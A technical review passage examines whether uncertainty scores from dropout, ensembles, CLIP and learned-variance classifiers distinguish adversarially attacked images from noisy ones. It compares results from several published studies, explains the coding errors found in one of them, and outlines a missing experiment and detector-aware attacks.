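Three studies from 2017 and 2018 measured a classifier's uncertainty on both attacked images and images with random noise. They used dropout or other *Bayesian* networks, which treat the weights as uncertain, and scored how much the sampled predictions disagreed or how spread out they were. None of the networks had a variance head, so the studies did not measure a learned variance. Their results are still relevant to whether short and long attacks push an uncertainty score in opposite directions, as the derivation above predicts for the learned variance. They also show how much a detector's success depends on which other images are in the test.

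### A noisy twin for each attacked image

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) paired each adversarial image with a copy of the same original to which they had added random noise of about the same size as the adversarial change. They used MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers, and attacked only images that the network had classified correctly.

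Besides FGSM, they ran BIM in two versions. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps and ends well past that point. For FGSM and both versions of BIM, they made the noisy twins by adding Gaussian noise, scaled so that the average Euclidean length of the change matched the attack's. JSMA and C&W change a limited number of pixels by a large amount, so for their twins they flipped the same number of randomly chosen pixels to extreme values.

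Their uncertainty score is the variance of the class probabilities over 50 passes with different units switched off. It is an epistemic score, calculated after the softmax. Smith and Gal later explained why it behaves much like mutual information. Replacing the logarithm in the mutual information with the first term of its series gives

$$I \approx \sum_c \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{tc}^2 - \bar p_c^2\right)$$

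where $p_{tc}$ is the probability of class $c$ in pass $t$. Each bracket is the variance of one class's probability. For the two models from the first section that predicted 99/1 and 1/99, the formula gives 0.48, while the exact mutual information is 0.64.

Feinman and colleagues combined this with a second score that doesn't involve uncertainty at all. It measures how densely training images surround the new image in the network's last hidden layer:

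$$K(x) = \sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{b^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ contains the features of the image, the sum covers the training images of the predicted class, and $b$ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. An adversarial image of a cat that the network classifies as a dog may still be far from the training images of dogs, which would give it a low density.

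The table shows how often an attacked image had higher dropout variance than its clean original or its noisy twin, and how often it had lower density than its twin.

| Attack | Digits: variance above clean | Digits: variance above noisy | Digits: density below noisy | CIFAR-10: variance above clean | CIFAR-10: variance above noisy | CIFAR-10: density below noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 90.0% | 74.7% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
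| BIM-A | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 35.6% | 86.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 99.1% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% | 89.6% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 96.6% | 97.5% | 92.9% | 88.2% | 90.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack and the attack that stops at the boundary usually left the image with a higher dropout variance than its twin. The attack that continues past the boundary (BIM-B) left the image with a lower variance than its twin in 96.4% of cases. The previous section derived the same reversal for a learned variance, but here it has a simpler explanation. As in the satellite study, the variance of the probabilities is small for any confident prediction, even if the sampled networks disagree about the logits. We therefore can't infer from the BIM-B result how a variance on the logits would have changed.

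For digits attacked with BIM-B, the uncertainty was higher than for the clean original in 60.7% of images, but higher than for the noisy twin in only 35.6%. Random noise of the same size raised the uncertainty more often than the attack did, so a comparison with clean images alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion about how attacked and noisy images differ.

Matching random noise to the size of the adversarial noise does not always make the comparison demanding. On CIFAR-10, BIM-A needed perturbations with an average length of only 0.48, or about 2 grey levels for each of the 3,072 pixel values. Random noise that weak hardly changes anything, so comparing adversarial images with their clean originals gives almost the same figure as comparing them with their noisy twins (83.4% and 83.3%).

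A logistic regression combining the two scores separated attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of 92.6% on digits, 90.2% on house numbers and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The paper plots separate curves for the two scores but reports AUROCs only for the combination, so the pairwise shares are the best guide to what each contributed. For BIM-A on digits, either score alone would probably have been enough. For BIM-B on CIFAR-10, where the combination reached 95.4%, flagging images with high dropout variance would have failed badly, so the classifier must have relied on the density or learned to treat low variance as a sign of an attack.

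The dropout score alone can detect simple attacks on digit images well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with a false alarm rate below 1%, but attackers who accounted for the score evaded it 98% of the time.

### Noise as strong as the attack

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, got a different result on handwritten digits. They tested four Bayesian networks, one with dropout and three that learn a probability distribution for the weights in different ways. They calculated predictive entropy, mutual information and the *variation ratio*, which is the share of sampled predictions that disagree with the most common one. If 70 of 100 sampled predictions are "4", the variation ratio is 0.30.

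Such a network's prediction is an average over random samples, so the researchers attacked that average. They drew 100 samples, averaged the probabilities, calculated the loss of that average and took one step along its gradient.

All three scores rose as the attack got stronger, and they rose in much the same way when the researchers added Gaussian noise instead. The researchers also plotted mutual information against the probability of the predicted class for FGSM images with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. For this plot, they computed the attack on a separate, ordinary classifier. The two sets of points looked very similar.

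They concluded that the networks treat both kinds of image as far from the training data and that one could consider using such networks to detect adversarial examples. That may be reasonable if all the other images are clean, but if some are noisy, a threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also flag the noisy images. The experiment is a negative result for telling attacks from noise, though an informal one, because the comparison is based on plots, without an AUROC.

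Before clipping, the adversarial perturbations and the noise had the same root-mean-square size, 0.5, because FGSM changes every pixel by exactly that amount. Clipping may have made the adversarial perturbations smaller. The paper describes clipping the adversarial images to the range from 0 to 1 but does not mention clipping the noisy ones. Digits have mostly black backgrounds, and clipping removes any change that would make a black pixel darker. If only the adversarial images were clipped, and half the changes to the black background were negative, the root-mean-square change there would have been about 0.35.

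Both perturbations were also very large. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. FGSM doesn't do that, but its changes are easy to see at this strength. The noise was visible too, and the networks' accuracy fell significantly once its standard deviation reached 0.5.

One of the four networks works much like one with a learned variance. It uses probabilistic backpropagation, which carries means and variances through the network layer by layer and ends with a normal distribution for the logits. The software then draws noisy logits and applies the softmax to each, as in Kendall and Gal's method. However, this variance comes from uncertainty about the weights, whereas a variance head learns its output directly from the image features. The researchers reported only scores calculated after the softmax.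 They suggest in a footnote examining the variance before the softmax, but did not pursue this.

This network's uncertainty rose steeply under both perturbations, even when they were too small to see. Yet it was very confident about some images made only of random pixels with the same average brightness and spread as real digits.

### Cats, dogs and a faulty comparison

Smith and Gal moved from small images to photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer and applied dropout only to the new part. Their 20 dropout samples therefore all used the same features and differed only in how they turned those features into probabilities.

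They expected mutual information to work better than entropy because of their test with blended digits, described in the first section. In a larger version with 3,000 halfway blends, entropy again did poorly at separating ambiguous digits from unrealistic ones, whereas mutual information was clearly higher for the unrealistic ones. A detector based on high entropy would therefore flag many natural images that are merely hard to classify.

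The test on photographs measured how well each score separated attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives the AUROCs for perturbations of up to 5 grey levels. FGM is the one-step attack, and MIM is an iterated attack that carries over some of the gradient from earlier steps.

| Attack | Entropy | Mutual information | Share of attacks that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
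| BIM | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| FGM | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| MIM | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |

Images from the iterated attacks tend to have low entropy, so reversing the entropy score gives an AUROC of 0.93 for BIM and 0.95 for MIM, well above any result from mutual information. Neither score detected the one-step attack well. That attack often failed to change the label, but excluding the failures did not help, with AUROCs of 0.465 for entropy and 0.497 for mutual information.

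Mixing clean and noisy images together hides the comparison that matters here, because the AUROC is then a weighted average of the results against each group:

$$A_{\text{mixed}} = \lambda A_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{noisy}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of clean images among those that nobody attacked. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary images, and both an attack and random noise raise it by 1.5. The AUROC is 0.86 against clean images and 0.50 against noisy ones. With equal numbers of each, the mixture gives 0.68, which looks moderately useful even though the score can't distinguish attacks from noise at all.

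The same formula limits what can be concluded from Smith and Gal's figures. If half the other images were noisy, the 0.728 for BIM would be consistent with any AUROC between 0.456 and 1 against the noisy images, depending on the AUROC against the clean ones. The entropy result is more informative, because an average of 0.071 means the AUROC is at most 0.142 against either group.

However, the noisy images turned out to be defective. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found that it had clipped the noisy photographs to values between 0 and 1, although the pixel values covered a range of about 235. This removed nearly all the content and left images that looked very much alike. The network's epistemic uncertainty on them was very low, so the attacked images had higher mutual information by comparison. (The code also drew the noise from a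 uniform distribution, although the paper describes it as Gaussian.)

With these images, if mutual information had an AUROC close to 1 against the "noisy" half, its AUROC against the clean half would be about 0.46, no better than guessing. That would explain how mutual information could appear to work.

Feng and colleagues found two more errors. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. It should use the average and spread of the current batch of images during training, and fixed values afterwards. The code left batch normalisation in training mode and processed the clean, noisy and attacked images separately, so an image's score could depend on which group it was in. The attack software also applied the softmax to outputs that were already probabilities, which weakened the attacks.

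After they corrected these errors, no evidence remained that either score could detect the attacks. When they removed the most uncertain images, accuracy on the rest stayed flat or fell, and mutual information did no better than entropy. With a stronger attack of 40 steps, the detector rejected more clean images than attacked ones. Iterated attacks may well lower this network's entropy, but the AUROCs of 0.04 to 0.07 quoted earlier do not reliably measure the size of the drop, and they are not evidence about ordinary sensor noise.

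### A cleaner test of entropy

Feng and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equalled the attacker's pixel limit. They used predictive entropy as the measure of uncertainty, removed the most uncertain images in steps, and measured the accuracy on the remaining images each time. They reported the mean of these accuracies, called the *average selective accuracy*. Suppose half the images are clean and classified correctly, and the other half are attacked and misclassified. A perfect detector then scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that removes all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

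The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 grey levels. PSVI and FSVI are two other ways of approximating a Bayesian network.

| Network | Clean and noisy | Clean and FGSM | Clean and PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 99.4% | 77.0% | 22.9% |
| PSVI | 99.4% | 82.4% | 19.8% |
| FSVI | 99.0% | 85.2% | 20.8% |

The networks still classified some FGSM images correctly, so their accuracies imply that random rejection would have scored between about 60% and 69% in that column. The actual scores are higher, so entropy helped to remove errors. For PGD, random rejection would have scored about 50%, and the actual scores are less than half of that. The PGD images usually had lower entropy than the clean ones, although the attack targeted only the classification.

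This supports the difference between one-step and iterated attacks without relying on the faulty images, but it is still indirect evidence about noise. The high scores in the first column mean the networks coped well with random noise, but Feng and colleagues did not put noisy and attacked images in the same mixture. Also, as explained earlier, entropy can fall without any change in a learned variance.

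### Why the results differ

The length of the attack explains much of the disagreement. If an uncertainty score first rises and then falls as an iterated attack continues, its AUROC against noisy images can go from well above 0.5 to nearly 0. A researcher who tests only one attack length might therefore find that the score is an excellent detector, that it is useless, or that it ranks noisy images above adversarial ones. Feinman and colleagues saw both extremes with the same network and attack method, depending on when the attack stopped. Rawat and colleagues used only one-step attacks.

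The results also depend on how strong the noise is. In the study by Feinman and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network classified 79.2% of noisy images correctly but less than 1% of the BIM images. A score that is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right would separate these two groups with an AUROC of about 0.89, even though it contains no information about the cause of the error. Dropout variance may separate them partly because it is higher when the classifier is wrong. With the much stronger noise that Rawat and colleagues used, the classifiers also made many errors on the noisy images, and the difference in uncertainty largely disappeared.

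A fairer test would therefore compare successful attacks with noisy images that the classifier also gets wrong. None of the three early studies did this. Weak noise rarely causes errors, so collecting such images would take either many noisy copies of each photograph or stronger noise, which would no longer match the attack in size.

The results also differed between data sets. After BIM-B, 35.6% of the digits had a higher dropout variance than their noisy copies, compared with 3.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks differed too, so we can't attribute this to the images alone. But digits have large areas of pure black, so almost any noise makes them look unlike the training data, whereas photographs already contain some grain. Results for digits are probably a poor guide to how noise affects a photograph.

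It is harder to say how much the choice of score mattered. In Smith and Gal's table, entropy and mutual information seem to disagree completely, but the faulty noisy images could have caused most of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues found no advantage for mutual information in the corrected version.

### Later tests

Recent studies still disagree about whether attacks raise or lower a model's uncertainty. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), three strong attacks lowered the entropy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tests covered 16 data sets, with a limit of 1 grey level and 100 steps per attack. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), FGSM and PGD attacks raised the uncertainty of a dropout network, from 0.222 to 5.614 for one image. Both studies compared attacked images only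 with clean ones, so neither shows whether random noise would have had the same effect.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measures how well uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions within each of three groups of CIFAR-10 photographs (clean, attacked and corrupted). For a network trained on adversarial images, the AUROCs are 86.8%, 77.7% and 85.1% respectively. These figures don't show whether uncertainty distinguishes attacked images from corrupted ones, because all three could be high even if those two groups had exactly the same range of uncertainties.

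The choice of comparison images also matters for several detectors that do not use the classifier's uncertainty. The detector in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) measures how abruptly an image changes from pixel to pixel, and the paper's control images have a smooth perturbation. Sensor grain also changes abruptly from pixel to pixel, so success on that test doesn't show that the detector could tell an attack from a grainy photograph.

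Researchers disagree about whether a detector should treat noisy images as clean or as attacks. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) treated them as clean when it retested the detector of Feinman and colleagues. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare an image's neighbours in a network's feature space with its neighbours after a secret rule has rounded the pixel values to prime numbers. They list natural corruptions among the attacks that a defence should handle, so flagging a noisy photograph is a success by their standard but a false alarm in the review's test. *USAD* (2026) instead adds noise to each image as a probe.

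Natural noise is also too varied to be a single comparison group. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) examined how much altering an image destabilizes the responses of several deepfake detectors. It compared the pattern of instability for each kind of natural degradation with the pattern for attacks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape.

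| Degradation | Similarity to attacks |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression (quality 50, 70 and 80) | above 0.92 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.890 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Poisson noise | 0.642 |

The stronger Gaussian noise was easier to tell from an attack than the weaker noise, and JPEG compression was the hardest. In a test on 24,404 images, a detector based on these patterns raised false alarms for nearly all real photographs with low JPEG quality. A study that used only strong Gaussian noise would have missed this problem. The same could happen with a learned variance, because compression and grain may resemble different kinds of ambiguous training images.

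The later experiment most similar to that of Feinman and colleagues is in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021). It also includes a clean and a noisy counterpart for each attacked image, and it estimates uncertainty from 50 dropout passes. The AUROCs below use only the epistemic score, with clean and noisy images mixed together. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

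| Images | Limit $\epsilon$ | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Digits | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Clothing | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Clothing | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

For digits and clothing, a larger limit made the iterated attacks harder to detect but made little difference for the one-step attack. This would be expected if the uncertainty of the iteratively attacked images had begun to fall back towards that of the other images. On CIFAR-10, the larger limit made the iterated attacks easier to detect. It is unclear from the figures alone why, because the researchers passed each score through a logistic regression, which learns from the data whether high or low values indicate an attack. An AUROC of 0.89 could mean that the attacked images had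 unusually high or unusually low uncertainty. Feinman and colleagues' results for BIM-B suggest that it was low.

Tuna and colleagues considered using Kendall and Gal's variance output but decided against it because standard attack software expects a network with a single output. A few lines of code could solve this by wrapping the network so that the attack receives only the class probabilities, averaged over the noise on the logits, while the researchers record the variance separately.

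## How attacks change the aleatoric part of uncertainty

A few studies report aleatoric uncertainty separately for attacked images, but none of them used a variance head. Their aleatoric scores are entropies computed from the class probabilities, and one such score can rise while another falls under the same attack.

### Three aleatoric scores for one ensemble

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* defines uncertainty relative to the model that makes the prediction. If this model gives the class probabilities $p$ and the true probabilities are $p^*$, then

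$$\underbrace{-\sum_c p_c \ln p^*_c}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{p^*_c}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Nobody knows $p^*$, so in practice the prediction of another model or an ensemble is used instead. The aleatoric term doesn't depend on this substitute, because it contains only $p$. It describes the predicting model and may be a poor measure of the noise in the data.

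With an ensemble, if $p$ comes from one chosen network, the aleatoric score is the entropy of that network's prediction. If $p$ is the average of all the networks' predictions, the score is the entropy of that average, which the usual split calls total uncertainty. If $p$ comes from a network picked at random for each prediction, the score is the expected entropy.

Suppose ten networks each assign a photograph probabilities of 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog. An attack then changes only one network's output, raising its probability for dog to 0.999.

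| Aleatoric score | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the attacked network | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Expected entropy | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The entropy of the average prediction doubles because the networks now disagree. In the usual split, that increase would count as epistemic, since the mutual information rises from 0 to 0.23.

### One-step and iterated attacks on one network

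The researchers attacked a single network with a limit of 8 grey levels. They used only images that the network had classified correctly and kept only the attacks that fooled it. The other uncertainty scores required more networks, which they obtained from an ensemble, from dropout, and from the Laplace approximation, which samples networks close to an already trained one.

FGSM raised the entropy of both the attacked network's prediction and the average prediction. The average prediction's entropy rose more, and the increase was largest with the ensemble. With the ensemble and with dropout, the aleatoric and total scores that used all the networks were best at telling FGSM images from clean ones. With the Laplace approximation, all the aleatoric and total scores did about equally well. Epistemic scores did worse with all three methods, which surprised the researchers. The paper shows the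 AUROCs only as bar charts, without printed values.

PGD lowered the entropy of the attacked network's prediction and slightly raised the entropy of the average prediction, as in the example above. It probably fooled the other networks less, because it used only the attacked network's gradients.

A detector that uses only the attacked network's entropy therefore can't use one threshold for both attacks. Suppose entropy is transformed to be normally distributed across clean images with a standard deviation of 1, and that FGSM raises it by 1.5 while PGD lowers it by 1.5. If the detector flags the 5% of clean images with the highest entropy, it catches 44% of the FGSM images and only 0.1% of the PGD images. If it flags the 5% with the lowest entropy, these two figures swap. If it flags the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5%, it catches 32% of the images from each attack.

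The researchers expected an attack on the average prediction to give similar results, because adversarial images often fool several similar networks. Similar results seem doubtful for PGD. If an attack made all ten networks in the example give dog a probability of 0.999, the entropy of their average would fall to 0.01 instead of rising to 0.41. The small rise under PGD may therefore depend on the attacker ignoring most of the ensemble.

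They also say they used the attacks only to study how the scores behave and do not claim any robustness to them. Neither attack was designed to keep the entropy normal, but an attacker who knew about the detector could do this, for instance by stopping PGD when the entropy returns to its original level.

### Natural corruptions in the same study

The same paper tested its scores on natural noise, using CIFAR-10 photographs with the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. At intermediate severities, the ensemble's epistemic scores distinguished corrupted images from clean ones better than its aleatoric and total scores did. At the highest severity, all three did equally well.

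Epistemic scores separated moderately corrupted images from clean ones better than aleatoric scores did, but aleatoric scores worked better for FGSM images. This does not show that comparing an image's two scores would distinguish FGSM from corruption, because the researchers compared each group only with clean images. The difference might also come from classification errors instead of the kind of noise, since the network misclassified every FGSM image in the test but probably still classified many of the moderately corrupted photographs correctly.

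The aleatoric scores also responded to unfamiliar images. The researchers tested 16 pairs of image collections, training on one and trying to detect images from the other. An epistemic score performed best in only one pair. Kendall and Gal's conclusion about unfamiliar data would suggest the opposite, but these aleatoric scores are entropies, which can rise just because the margins shrink.

On CIFAR-10 test images, the expected entropy and the entropy of the average prediction ranked the images in nearly the same order. On LSUN, a dataset of scenes not used in training, the rank correlations between most uncertainty scores were very low. Researchers therefore can't assume that two aleatoric scores that are interchangeable on clean images will remain so under attack.

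### Evidence in CLIP

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* calculates both kinds of uncertainty from a single network. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, does the same for a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog", and measures how similar the two lists are. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and the class whose sentence is most similar to the image wins. The researchers convert the similarity $q_k$ of each class into an amount of *evidence*:

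$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{q_k + 1}{0.07}\right)$$

An increase of 0.05 in similarity roughly doubles the evidence. The $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average gives class $k$ the probability $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the total evidence. The distribution becomes narrower as $\alpha_0$ grows.

The aleatoric score is the expected entropy of class probabilities drawn from this distribution. The epistemic score is $C/(\alpha_0 + C)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes:

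| Evidence for cat and dog | Probability of cat | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The aleatoric and epistemic scores are both computed from the same similarities, and CLIP never learned a separate noise estimate. An attack lowers the epistemic score if it mainly raises the wrong class's similarity, which adds evidence, and raises the score if it mainly lowers the true class's similarity, which removes evidence. In both cases, the aleatoric score should rise as the two similarities become closer, then fall if the wrong class's similarity becomes much higher than the true class's.

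In the tests mentioned earlier, three white-box attacks lowered CLIP's entropy: PGD, CW and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Average accuracy across the 16 data sets fell from 64.5% to 3.5% under PGD, 4.1% under CW and 0.5% under AutoAttack. Entropy fell on most of the data sets, so CLIP usually became more confident as its accuracy dropped.

The paper charts the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty but states only that attacks can distort both. It calculates the aleatoric score at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01 and explains that, at this temperature, the score coincides with predictive entropy. The aleatoric score should therefore have fallen on most data sets, as predictive entropy did. The epistemic score would have been close to zero for every image at 0.01, so the paper calculates it at 0.07 instead. Because the temperatures differ, the two reported scores are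 not parts of one total.

They argue that changing the temperature affects only the size of the scores, not the order of the images. This is true of entropy with two classes but can fail with three. Suppose one image has the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.82. Halving the temperature leaves the first at 0.69 but lowers the second to 0.35, which reverses their order. Because an AUROC depends only on the order of the images, the choice of temperature could change the AUROC.

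### What the fine-tuning restores

To correct the misplaced confidence, the researchers trained the image part of CLIP further on attacked images and left the text part alone. They call the method UCAT. Its loss is

$$L = \text{cross-entropy on the attacked image} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\alpha_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha)\big)$$

The second term penalises differences between the Dirichlet distributions of the attacked image and its clean original, so it covers both the class probabilities and the total evidence. After this training, attacks reduced entropy less, and the ranking of clean and attacked images by uncertainty was more consistent. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 64.5% to 54.2%.

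Matching the total evidence seems to matter. When the researchers matched only the softmax probabilities, average accuracy was about 45% on clean images and 30% under PGD, compared with 54.2% and 32.2% for the full method. The direction of the KL divergence mattered even more. When they swapped the two distributions, average accuracy was 36.7% on clean images and 25.0% under PGD.

This method makes the confidence more trustworthy, but it is not designed to detect attacks. If the second term reached zero, an attacked image would have the same aleatoric and epistemic scores as its clean original, so neither score could reveal the attack. The study also doesn't include random noise, so it is unclear whether noise of one grey level would have changed CLIP's entropy.

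### A loss that lets variance survive

Däubener and Fischer (2020), in *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*, tested a network whose loss resembles the one for learned variance. Its weights are drawn from a normal distribution instead of being fixed, so each draw gives a slightly different prediction. They call the model an *infinite mixture* because it averages over infinitely many possible networks.

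A standard Bayesian network of this kind calculates a loss for each draw and then averages the losses. Däubener and Fischer first average the probability of the true class and then take the logarithm, as Kendall and Gal do with noise on the logits. One bad draw then costs less, so the network has less reason to make all the draws agree. (Both losses also include a penalty that keeps the weight distribution close to a starting assumption.)

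Their *predictive variance* is the variance of a class's softmax probability over 100 draws, and they report the largest value among the ten classes. It is an epistemic score because it measures disagreement due to uncertain weights. The experiment is still relevant to a learned variance because the loss tolerates both kinds of variance in the same way.

Both kinds of network were attacked with PGD at a strength of 0.25. AUROC, averaged over ten training runs, measures how well each score separates attacked images from ordinary test images.

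| Loss | Score | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability first | Predictive variance | 0.734 | 0.509 |
| Average probability first | Entropy | 0.742 | 0.537 |
| Average the losses | Predictive variance | 0.624 | 0.344 |
| Average the losses | Entropy | 0.697 | 0.348 |

With the new loss, the variance was moderately useful for detecting attacks on digits but useless on clothing. With the standard loss, attacked pictures of clothing tended to have lower variance than ordinary ones, so reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.656. The variance score did far better on unfamiliar images, separating digits from pictures of letters with an AUROC of about 0.95 for both losses.

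Part of the new loss's advantage may come from weaker attacks. PGD estimated its gradient from a single draw of the weights, which is noisier when the draws disagree more. In one training run, 9,042 attacks succeeded on the standard digit network and 4,818 on the network trained with the new loss. Drawing 5 or 100 samples per gradient made the attacks stronger and reduced the new network's advantage in accuracy. Däubener and Fischer ran the detection test only with single-draw gradients, so a stronger attack might lower the 0.734 result.

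The new network's variance scored slightly higher, 0.783 on digits and 0.551 on clothing, when only successful attacks were compared with correctly classified test images. Failed attacks therefore do not explain the modest scores.

The difference between digits and clothing could come from how far the attacks went past the decision boundary. More of the attacks on the new clothing network succeeded (7,477 in the same run), which suggests that a strength of 0.25 was more than many of these images needed. The variance for those images would then have been more likely to rise and fall again. But Däubener and Fischer did not report the variance at different attack strengths, so this is a guess.

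### Why entropy cannot test the reversal

These results look much like the reversal derived earlier, in which one-step attacks tend to raise the learned variance and long iterated attacks tend to lower it. The entropy of a single attacked network rose under FGSM and fell under PGD. CLIP's entropy also fell under iterated attacks, as Smith and Gal had found with dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* reports a counterexample, in which PGD raised one image's dropout uncertainty. One image is weak evidence against the pattern, and a larger perturbation limit might still have lowered the uncertainty.

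Entropy could follow this pattern even if the learned variance never changed. The table shows this for the earlier example of an image that starts with a margin of 1.5 and a variance of 8. The last column uses the same margins but keeps the variance at 8.

| | Learned variance | Entropy | Entropy with the variance fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8.0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| After 2 small steps | 11.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
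| After 4 small steps | 8.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| After 10 small steps | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| One large step | 59 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

During the iterated attack, the entropy columns for the two networks are nearly the same, although one network's variance rises by half and then falls to less than a third of its original value. It would be hard to tell from the entropy alone which network's variance was changing.

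With the large step, the variance rises from 8 to 59, but the entropy falls from 0.63 to 0.42 because the margin has become strongly negative. Entropy and variance can therefore move in opposite directions, so the rise in entropy under FGSM in the ensemble study does not show that a learned variance would have risen. That rise needs another explanation, such as many images ending up close to the boundary.

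Expected entropy can be even more misleading in a network with noise on its logits. With two classes, a margin of zero and no noise, the entropy is 0.69. If noise adds 4 to the margin or subtracts 4 from it, each noisy copy gives one class a probability of 0.982, so the expected entropy falls to 0.09 even though the learned variance has risen. An attack that raised the learned variance of an ambiguous image could therefore appear to reduce its aleatoric uncertainty.

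### The missing experiment

No published study appears to train a variance head and report its output on clean, noisy and attacked versions of the same images. Most of the studies above lack both a variance head and a comparison with noise, and the rest lack one of the two.

*Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) comes close, giving the means and covariances of a digit classifier's outputs for a clean image, an image with Gaussian noise and an attacked image. But the network calculates these covariances by passing random samples through its layers, and they describe the probabilities after the softmax. The paper shows one image of each type, and the noise and the attack do not seem to be equally strong. The noise has a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.32), whereas the attack has a strength of 0.1.

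A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could train a classifier with input-dependent noise on the logits, as Collier and colleagues describe, and choose test images that it classifies correctly. For each image, they would make one copy with noise of the same size as the attack and another with enough noise that the classifier gets it wrong. They would run FGSM once and save the PGD image after every step, so that the result would not depend on when PGD stopped. For each copy, they would record the margin and the variance of the difference between the top two logits, both before the softmax.

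The most informative comparison would match attacked and noisy images by margin. If their variances were also the same, the variance would add no information about an attack beyond the class scores. Running each attack once using the full loss and once using only the mean logits would show how much of any change occurs because altering the variance directly helps the attacker. The experiments would also need to be repeated with several separately trained networks, because the labels do not determine the variance.

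## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate

In the experiments so far, the attackers tried only to change the predicted class. An attacker who knows that a detector checks the variance can also try to keep the variance normal. Even if a trained variance head reacted differently to ordinary attacks and natural noise, such an attacker might be able to remove the difference.

### Two goals at once

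A variance head belongs to the same network as the class scores, so anyone who can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can also compute the gradient of the variance. The attacker can then look for a small change $\delta$ that makes the following as large as possible:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $D$ measures how strongly the image triggers the detector, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. For a variance detector, $D$ could be the distance between $h=\log\sigma^2$ and its usual range.

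The earlier linear example shows roughly how much the second goal weakens the attack. The attack there lowered the margin by 12.3 and, if 55% of its pixel changes also pushed $h$ upwards, raised $h$ by 1.23. The attacker can cancel this rise by reversing 5% of all the changes, chosen from those that raised $h$. The attack then lowers the margin by 11.1 instead of 12.3.

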